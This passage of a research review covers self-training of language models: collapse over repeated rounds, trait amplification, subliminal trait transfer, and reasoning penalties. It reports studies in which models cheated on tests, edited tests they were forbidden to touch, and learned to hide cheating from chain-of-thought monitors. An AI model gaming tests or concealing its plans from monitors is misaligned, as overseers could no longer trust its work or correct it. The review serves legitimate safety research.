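Lin then ran shorter chains of ten 20-step stages, with each stage normally continuing from the end of the previous one. The 7-billion-parameter model finished at 11.8% on average with REINFORCE and 20.7% with GRPO. But within each stage, both methods lost about 17 points between the peak and the end. GRPO helped mainly by carrying more of the gains into the next stage. REINFORCE reached 22.2% when each stage started from the previous stage's best checkpoint and stopped three steps after the point where the previous stage had peaked. With only three to five runs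 per method, the difference between this result and GRPO's could easily be chance.

Damage can also stay hidden until someone trains the model again. In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned* (September 2026), Sheikh trained three versions of Qwen3.5-9B-Base on the model's own correct solutions to mathematics problems, with the same number of updates for each. The first was trained on 579 solutions about eight times each, and the second on 4,480 different solutions once each. The third was trained on the same problems as the first, equally often, but with a new solution nearly every time. Sheikh then fine-tuned all three on everyday instructions unrelated to mathematics.

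| Solutions in the reasoning training | Accuracy afterwards | After one pass of instruction tuning | After a shorter, harsher version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same ones, about eight times | 95.4% | 86.0% | 59.3% |
| Different ones, once each | 94.6% | 94.8% | 94.7% |
| New ones for the same problems | 94.6% | 95.0% | 94.9% |

The harm came from repeating the same texts, since repeating only the problems was harmless. After the harsher version, just five updates on new correct solutions restored nearly all of the lost accuracy, so the model had kept its ability to reason but stopped using it. Accuracy fell in every run, though the size of the loss varied widely.

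This matters for loops that accumulate data. If a developer keeps training the latest model and makes one pass through all the data each round, then after eight rounds the model will have trained on the first round's traces eight times. Restarting from the base model, or sampling new solutions to the old problems, would avoid the repetition. Sheikh tested new solutions but did not test this kind of loop.

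### Why the first rounds can help and later ones hurt

Several of these runs improved before they declined, as did Zhang's unfiltered model. In *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts*, Wu, Yang and Sun (2026) explain how the same procedure can cause both. They study linear regression with more features than examples. The first model learns from noisy labels. Each later model trains on new inputs that the previous model labels, with no noise added.

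With fewer examples than features, a new model can recover only the part of its predecessor that lies in the directions its examples cover. Noise from the first fit is spread across all directions, so every round removes a large share of it. If the true signal lies in a direction along which the inputs vary a lot, it fades slowly, because nearly every set of examples covers that direction well. In that case, early rounds remove more noise than signal, but once most of the noise is gone, further rounds mainly remove signal.

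In their simplest case, the error from forgetting after t rounds of self-training is

Bₜ = r²s · (1 − (s/(s + τ))ᵗ⁺¹)²

Here r² is the size of the signal, s is how much the inputs vary along its direction (compared with 1 in every other direction), and τ is the number of features per example minus 1. The error from noise shrinks by a factor of 1 + τ each round, apart from a small amount that each new fit adds. With two features per example, s = 25, r = 1 and a noise variance of 4, the formulas give these rounded values:

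| Rounds of self-training | Error from forgetting | Error from noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 4.04 | 4.07 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 2.05 | 2.19 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 1.06 | 1.37 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 1.09 |
| 4 | 0.79 | 0.31 | 1.10 |
| 5 | 1.10 | 0.18 | 1.28 |
| 10 | 3.07 | 0.04 | 3.11 |

The best time to stop is after the third round. A noisier start would move that point later, because there would be more noise to remove.

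Weak signals fade much faster than strong ones. After five rounds, the model keeps 79% of a signal with s = 25 but only 9% of one with s = 2. This resembles early model collapse, in which the model loses the rare parts of the data first. In a reasoning model, the noise might correspond to occasional slips and unfinished answers, and the weak signals to methods the model seldom uses.

That comparison is only an analogy, because Wu and colleagues didn't test language models. Error did fall and then rise in the same way when they trained an image classifier on its own labels, at a moderate level of label noise. Their theory doesn't include filters, and its models get no new information about the right answers after the first round, so it best fits unfiltered self-training. An answer check adds such information every round, which could delay or prevent the decline.

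### The generalization gap

Without true answers, a loop can stop improving long before it collapses. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, June 2026) measures how far self-training falls short of training with true answers. It uses Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which some people always lie, the others always tell the truth, and the solver must work out who is who from their statements. Puzzles with more people are harder.

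The model wrote eight solutions to each puzzle and judged each one 16 times. The researchers labelled a solution right or wrong if at least 60% of its judgements agreed, and discarded the rest. They then used direct preference optimisation to make the model prefer the solutions it had judged right, and repeated the process with the new model. The table shows results for Gemma 3 4B, which trained only on puzzles with two or three people.

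| Training | 2–3 people | 4–5 people | 6–8 people | Average | Average pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 31.0% | 10.3% | 31.0% | 78.0% |
| One self-judged round | 70.9% | 45.4% | 17.5% | 40.7% | 77.4% |
| Two self-judged rounds | 74.2% | 46.9% | 20.3% | 43.3% | 78.2% |
| Three self-judged rounds | 75.2% | 49.6% | 19.7% | 44.1% | 78.8% |
| One round with true answers | 78.4% | 52.6% | 21.4% | 46.6% | not reported |
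| One self-judged round, then one with true answers | 82.4% | 58.6% | 30.2% | 53.2% | not reported |

The self-judged rounds improved accuracy on puzzles harder than those in training. But pass@32 hardly changed, so the model mostly became more reliable on puzzles it could already solve within 32 attempts. Unlike the self-distilled Qwen3-8B, it didn't lose coverage.

The gains after the first round are less certain than they appear in the table. Qi and colleagues tried four agreement thresholds in each later round, and the table shows only the best result for each round. The other three thresholds gave between 40.4% and 42.6% in the third round, below the best second-round result. By contrast, a second round that used true answers instead of self-judgements added 12.5 points to the first round's 40.7%.

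The model's judgments improved along with its answers. Given 50 correct and 50 incorrect solutions, it accepted 26 of the correct ones and 21 of the incorrect ones before training, and 31 and 9 after one round. It still rejected 19 correct solutions, which then couldn't be used as good examples. Qi and colleagues identify this as an important bottleneck.

A more capable model nearly closed the gap. Gemma 3 12B criticised and revised its own solutions, and the researchers trained it to prefer the corrected versions to the faulty ones. Its accuracy rose from 47.5% to 52.8%, while one round with true answers reached 53.6%. The 1-billion-parameter version gained nothing from revision. At least on puzzles like these, the gap therefore depends on how well the model can judge and correct its own work.

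### When traits grow stronger

Accuracy and pass@k don't measure whether a model is becoming more flattering or more pessimistic. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, May 2026) tests whether such traits grow when models train on their predecessors' outputs. Repeating an idempotent operation has no further effect.

The researchers studied seven traits: a mystical and effusive tone ("bliss"), bad advice of the kind a misaligned model might give, hopelessness, superstitious optimism ("lucky"), sycophancy, pessimism about NVIDIA's stock, and contempt for humanity. For each trait, they first trained a model on a small set of examples to give it the trait, then trained a series of models, each on the previous model's outputs. GPT-4o-mini scored every model's answers to 12 questions from 1 to 100 for how strongly they showed the trait.

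A run counted as amplification if the score in the fourth cycle or later was at least 15 points above that of the first model with the trait. Suppose that model scores 40 and the models from the next five cycles score 44, 58, 49, 51 and 56. The run counts because the fifth-cycle score is 16 points above 40. If the fifth-cycle score had been 50, the run wouldn't count, even though the second-cycle score was 18 points above 40.

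The researchers compared three kinds of training.

| Training | Starting point each cycle | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on chat responses | Original model | Traits mostly persisted or faded |
| Fine-tuning on free-form documents | Original model | 12 amplifications in 270 trials |
| Preference training | Previous model | Reliable amplification of some traits |

Small changes could stop fine-tuning on chat responses from amplifying a trait. With 24 initial examples, the lucky trait grew in two settings, but with 26 it had almost vanished by the sixth cycle. Roe and colleagues used new random seeds to repeat the runs in which the trait had grown. It grew again in 43 of the 170 repeats that reused the first model with the trait, but in only 1 of the 170 that retrained that model. More data made traits last longer but didn't strengthen them.

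For preference training, the researchers used direct preference optimisation, with the previous model's responses as the preferred ones and the original model's as the rejected ones. "Bliss" and "lucky" grew strongly, contempt for humanity grew moderately, and misalignment barely changed. The growth mostly disappeared when each cycle restarted from the original model.

To see why, suppose the original model scores 10 for a trait and the previous model scores 30. A new model that restarts from the original begins at 10 and learns to write more like the previous model. If it gets 90% of the way, it reaches 28, and its successor reaches about 26. A model that continues from the previous one begins at 30. Training still pushes it towards responses that score 30 and away from responses that score 10, and the model can widen that difference by going past 30. If it does, the next cycle starts from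 that higher score.

The method's built-in limit on change doesn't prevent this. The loss for each pair of responses is −log σ(β · m), where σ is the logistic function, β sets how strongly the method resists change, and

m = log(π(preferred) / π_ref(preferred)) − log(π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected))

Here π is the probability that the model being trained gives a response, and π_ref is the probability that the cycle's starting model gives the same response. The two are equal at the start of every cycle, so m is zero then, no matter how far earlier cycles moved the model. DeepSeek-R1's KL penalty had the same weakness, because its developers kept replacing the reference model.

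Continuing training from the previous model doesn't amplify traits on its own. Roe and colleagues also did this with document training, on one model, and found no amplification. Training a model only to imitate its predecessor doesn't push it beyond that predecessor, whereas preference training also pushes it away from the original.

Amplification usually made the responses less coherent. After fine-tuning on chat responses, the model with the strongest lucky trait wrote little except emojis. Preference-trained models stayed more coherent, but in a representative run the sentences had become very short by the fourth cycle. In the lucky runs, the number of plausible next tokens, a common measure of variety, rose along with the trait and fell only in the three runs where coherence broke down.

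These were conversational traits, not features of reasoning traces. The training prompts mostly asked for advice on everyday problems, and no filter checked whether the responses were correct. A reasoning habit such as hedging or double-checking might not drift in the same way. The source of the preference pairs probably matters too. Qi and colleagues also continued preference training from the latest model, but both responses in each of their pairs came from that model, so a trait would grow only if the model's own judgements favoured it. In Roe and colleagues' design, any consistent difference between the previous model and the original could grow.

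## What a filter on the text of a trace does not remove

Deleting from the training data every text that shows an unwanted trait may not stop a model from passing that trait to its successor. In 2025, researchers removed every cheating solution to a programming problem from a training set, and the model they trained on the rest still cheated more than before.

### Honest solutions that taught a model to cheat

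The model was GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. Each problem came with test cases, one of which was wrong. For example, the expected output for the smallest of 10, 20 and 0 might be 20. A program could pass every test only by treating that input as a special case, and the researchers counted this as cheating.

1. Generate: the model solved the problems under a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the problem. It told the model to pass the tests even if that meant special-casing a wrong one. A judge found cheating in 28% of the solutions.
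2. Filter: the researchers sampled ten solutions per problem, picked one honest solution at random where there was one, and deleted any cheating that remained. This left 146 examples.
3. Train: they fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on these examples, either with the same system prompt or without it.

They then tested the models on new problems of the same kind. The model trained with the prompt cheated less than the original, while the one trained without it cheated significantly more, almost as often as a model trained only on cheating solutions. That last comparison is a little unfair because the cheating-only model's training examples included the system prompt, so it may have learned to cheat mainly when told to.

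Leftover cheating in the dataset probably did not cause the effect. The judge missed two or three cases, which the lead researcher found by hand and removed. The effect had also appeared in a multiple-choice version that needed no judge, because the model reasoned and then picked either an honest or a cheating program.

The researchers think this is almost certainly not why leading models cheat today. But other pipelines also change the prompt between generation and training. STaR, for instance, deletes the hints from its prompts.

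### What the filter left in the reasoning

The filter checked only the final program for cheating, so the reasoning before it stayed in the dataset. The model mentioned a test case in half of the 146 traces, said it intended to pass the tests in 32%, and pointed out that a test was wrong in 20%. Of ten traces chosen at random, the lead researcher considered seven innocent, two suspicious and one borderline. In one of the suspicious traces, the model noticed the wrong test, considered adding a condition to get around it, and then wrote the correct program. Fine-tuning on that trace reinforces the thought of cheating as well as the correct program.

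An example with invented numbers, chosen to match the 28% and the 50%, shows how this could increase cheating. Suppose that with the system prompt, 60% of traces discuss the tests, and the model cheats in 40% of those and 10% of the others, which gives 28% overall. After the filter removes the traces with cheating, half of the remaining traces still discuss the tests.

Suppose that, without the system prompt, the model discusses the tests in 10% of its traces and so cheats 13% of the time. If training raises that 10% to 50% and changes nothing else, the model will cheat 25% of the time. The honest programs in the training set should also make cheating less likely, whether or not a trace discusses the tests, but they would have to cut the cheating rate in both cases by almost half to cancel the increase. One commenter in the online discussion of the experiment suggested that they might not,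 because a model may change how it reasons more readily than what it answers, and its answers then follow its reasoning.

The same arithmetic fits the results for other models. GPT-4o cheated more after training on GPT-4o-mini's honest solutions without the system prompt, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which cheated often to begin with, cheated less. In the invented example, a model that already discusses the tests in 80% of its traces cheats 34% of the time, so reducing that share to 50% lowers its cheating to 25%. All of these models still cheated more after training without the prompt than after training with it.

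Filtering the reasoning as well with a simple word filter would be wasteful. Removing every trace that mentions a test would discard about 73 of the 146 examples, including the 29 or so that correctly identify a wrong test, as a careful programmer should. Changing the prompts may work better. *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* describes the reverse arrangement, in which the training prompt encourages bad behaviour more than the generation prompt did. Models trained this way picked up less of several bad habits, including deception and writing code only to pass the tests, without any change to the scoring.

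The researchers did not train a model on the programs alone or on rewritten reasoning, so it is also unclear how much of the effect a perfect filter on the reasoning would remove. The lead researcher guessed that halving the mentions of tests would shrink the effect by 40% in GPT-4o-mini and by 70% in the other models. The guess was lower for GPT-4o-mini because that model had written the traces itself, and a model's own text may carry a second kind of signal that no reader can see.

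### Signals with no visible meaning

Cloud and colleagues discovered this kind of signal in 2025 and called its effect subliminal learning. In their best-known experiment, they used a system prompt to tell a teacher model that it loved a certain animal, such as cats. The teacher then continued lists of random numbers. The researchers deleted every response that contained anything but numbers and fine-tuned a student, a copy of the model without the prompt, on the rest. The student named cats as its favourite animal much more often than before. The effect appeared in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-class models and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The method could also transmit misaligned behaviour.

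The numbers don't seem to be a code that a better reader could learn. Cloud and colleagues couldn't identify the trait by showing the data to other language models, and shuffling the numbers within each response destroyed the effect. Later work found that paraphrasing also destroys it.

*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) tests whether the signal depends on meaning. A cat-loving model might write more nines because people say that cats have nine lives. If such associations carried the signal, adding random noise to the model's weights should weaken it. Hadley and Gultepe added the same noise to teacher and student, and the transfer became 1.9 times stronger in Gemma 2B and 1.3 times stronger in Llama 3.1 8B. They conclude that accidental connections in the weights probably play a key role, though not necessarily the only one.

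This would explain why the teacher and student usually need to share a base model. If a preference for cats makes one model write 087 slightly more often, training an identical copy on its numbers pushes the copy towards whatever produces them, including the preference for cats. In a different model, the same numbers are accidentally linked to other things. However, a later study found transfer between different models when the prompts covered a wide range of subjects.

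In the perfect-labels experiment, the effect was strongest in GPT-4o-mini, as we would expect if subliminal learning contributed. But the models also differed in how often they cheated at the start, so this is weak evidence. The increase in GPT-4o and the explicit references to tests in the traces make a purely subliminal explanation unlikely. Subliminal learning is a concern for self-training in general because the model writing the traces and the model learning from them nearly always share a base model.

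### How easily the signal gets through

Subliminal learning depends heavily on how the student is trained. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones, whose number depends on a setting called the rank. The effect was strongest at middle ranks and absent when they trained all the model's weights.

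The system prompt also had to match. The table shows how often Qwen students named the wolf as their favourite animal after training at rank 32 on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher. The original model did so 8.9% of the time.

| System prompt in training | Tested with Qwen's default prompt | Tested with no prompt | Tested with a ChatGPT prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default | 50.4% | 12.9% | 19.9% |
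| ChatGPT | 0.7% | 13.0% | 95.7% |
| None | 2.3% | 16.0% | 18.8% |

A student that seemed obsessed with wolves under one prompt could seem normal under another, so a developer who tested it only with the second prompt would miss the trait.

Some results suggest that subliminal learning is more robust than Nief and colleagues conclude. They consider it a fragile side effect of LoRA. They found no effect in Llama 3.1, for example, but Hadley and Gultepe's Llama students of prompted teachers chose the target animal almost every time. Both groups used LoRA, but Hadley and Gultepe trained on 30,000 examples instead of 10,000 and tuned their settings for each model.

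Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, separate two questions that are easy to confuse: whether the data contain the signal, and whether a particular student picks it up. Suppose a teacher with system prompt s* wrote the data. The average loss of the original model on those data, when given some other prompt s, is

L(s) = H + D(p(· | s*) ‖ p(· | s))

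where H is the teacher's own unpredictability, which doesn't depend on s, and D is the KL divergence, averaged over the questions. The divergence is zero when s is the teacher's prompt, so in principle no other prompt predicts the data as well. On held-out number lists, the loss was 0.410 with the true prompt and 0.516 with Qwen's default one, even though none of the lists mentioned an animal.

The method searches for the missing prompt. It first learns a string of vectors that makes the data more predictable when used in place of the system prompt. It then prompts the model to put that string into words, and keeps the sentences that lower the loss. The recovered prompt named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs, compared with 7 of 20 for the best existing method and none for the others.

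It sometimes found the trait in data that had no effect on an ordinary student. Changing the training, for instance by updating only the vectors that represent tokens, could then make the student learn the trait from the same data. A dataset that looks safe after one kind of fine-tuning may therefore not be safe after another.

A developer could run the same search on a set of reasoning traces. In tests that mixed the number lists with unrelated data, the search identified the trait whenever the mixture still changed the student's behaviour. But Hu and colleagues used number lists and preference data, and a reasoning dataset would have many other features for the search to pick up.

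A developer could also break the signal by having an unrelated model paraphrase the traces. But the traces would then no longer be in the model's own words, and in experiments with GASP, models learned much better from repairs in their own words than from GPT-5's. Paraphrasing would also leave in any visible talk of cheating.

### Penalising what a trace says

A developer could penalise the model for writing traces that discuss cheating, instead of deleting them. This is appealing because models often state their plans openly. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, March 2025) describes how OpenAI used GPT-4o to monitor a more capable reasoning model during training on programming tasks. The model had discovered two tricks that worked on nearly every task: ending the program before all the tests had run, and raising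 an error that caused the tests to be skipped. GPT-4o caught 60% of these cases when it could see only the model's actions and outputs, and 95% when it could also read the reasoning.

The researchers then tested the effect of making GPT-4o's verdict on the reasoning part of the reward. They used a less advanced model that was able to edit the tests, although its instructions forbade this. A solution counted as cheating if it passed the edited tests but failed the original ones. Without a penalty, cheating rose steadily, and GPT-4o eventually caught nearly all of it because the model stated its plans so openly.

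With the penalty, the model at first became more capable and cheated no more than the unpenalised one. As training continued, it learned to write innocent-looking reasoning while still cheating at a significant rate. Baker and colleagues call this obfuscated reward hacking, a form of evaluator gaming in which the scorer cannot detect what the model leaves out of its reasoning.

Google later got a similar result by accident. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also reached the model's written reasoning. They give it as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes there. The run was small and not part of any released model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the changes over the course of training:

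| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Features of solutions associated with cheating | Up 26% |
| Frequency of words related to cheating | Down 61% |
| Share of cheating that the reasoning didn't mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

In a comparable run where the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning, the model's references to cheating stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the fall in such references in the other run.

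The 61% fall overstates the decline in open cheating. If there were 100 cases of cheating at the start, about 89 were open and 11 silent. If cheating then rose by 26%, as the features of the solutions suggest, there were 126 cases at the end, about 80 open and 46 silent. In that case, open cheating fell by only about 10%, while silent cheating quadrupled. Even if the total had stayed at 100, open cheating would have fallen only to about 64. The model may therefore have used fewer telltale words even where its reasoning still mentioned the cheating. A developer relying on a word count would have seen a large improvement even though cheating had become more common.

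Some models may be better able than others to keep their plans out of the text. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes Google's figures and points out that Gemini models generally have more control over their written reasoning than OpenAI's models. It is an open question whether this control makes them quicker to hide cheating under a penalty.

### Why the penalty rewards silence

Because GRPO's rewards are relative, a penalty can strengthen the behaviour it misses. Suppose a model attempts a hard problem eight times. It fails the tests in five honest attempts and passes them in three by cheating, twice openly and once silently.

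| Attempt | Advantage without the penalty | Advantage if open cheating earns 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Honest failure (5) | −0.77 | −0.38 |
| Open cheating (2) | +1.29 | −0.38 |
| Silent cheating (1) | +1.29 | +2.65 |

The penalty stops training from reinforcing open cheating, but it doubles the advantage of the silent attempt, which is now the only one with a reward. If one honest attempt had succeeded, it would share that advantage. Baker and colleagues may have seen benefits early on because the penalty mostly helps honest solutions while silent cheating is rare. But each time silent cheating succeeds, it becomes more likely.

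The penalty can have such effects even when it doesn't target cheating. Baker and colleagues note that developers might put pressure on reasoning for other reasons, for example to make it fit to show to users or to shorten it and save money. They suggest showing users a summary written by another model, so that the reasoning can stay as it is. They had not found shorter reasoning to be a problem so far, though it gives a monitor less to read.

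### Filtering once and filtering every round

A filter applied once to finished traces can't teach the model that wrote them to hide anything. Suppose 1,000 traces pass the tests, 200 of them contain cheating, and 11.2% of those 200 don't mention it, as at the start of Google's run. Removing all the open cheating leaves 822 traces, about 22 of which contain cheating, so the share falls from 20% to under 3%. If the model had already trained under a penalty and 36.4% of its cheating traces were silent, the same filter would leave about 73 cheating traces among 873, or 8%. A developer who filters by wording should therefore know whether earlier training rewarded or penalized wording, even if another company trained the model.

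Removing the words also doesn't remove whatever caused the behaviour. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained models to write a kind of annotation in their programs more often when a task looked like a test than like real use. They then resampled parts of the reasoning until their detector found no mention of being tested. One model still used the annotations more in test-like settings, with a gap of 7.0%, and in a smaller model the gap was 65.3%.

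Repeating a filter every round makes it act more like a penalty. If the next model reproduced the 822 filtered traces exactly, all its cheating would be silent, and the same filter would remove nothing. Cheating would still be rare on average, but not on the hardest problems. Suppose in 100 attempts at one of these, the model finds one honest solution and cheats 20 times, twice silently. The filter keeps three traces, two of which contain cheating. Training on them teaches the model to usually handle such problems by cheating silently. Repeatedly filtering traces by their hedging words carries a similar risk.

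Fine-tuning on filtered traces should still cause a model to hide its cheating less than a penalty in reinforcement learning does. Fine-tuning gives a trace that cheats without saying so the same weight as any other trace that passes, while GRPO gives it extra weight when it is the only success in its group. But none of these experiments compared the two methods over the same number of rounds.

A monitor may have some influence on what a model learns even if it never affects the reward. During OpenAI's main training run, the researchers used flagged traces only to find and fix the flaws that made cheating possible. Baker and colleagues warn that this could slowly favour tricks the monitor can't detect, because nobody fixes the flaws those tricks exploit, although they had seen no evidence of this.
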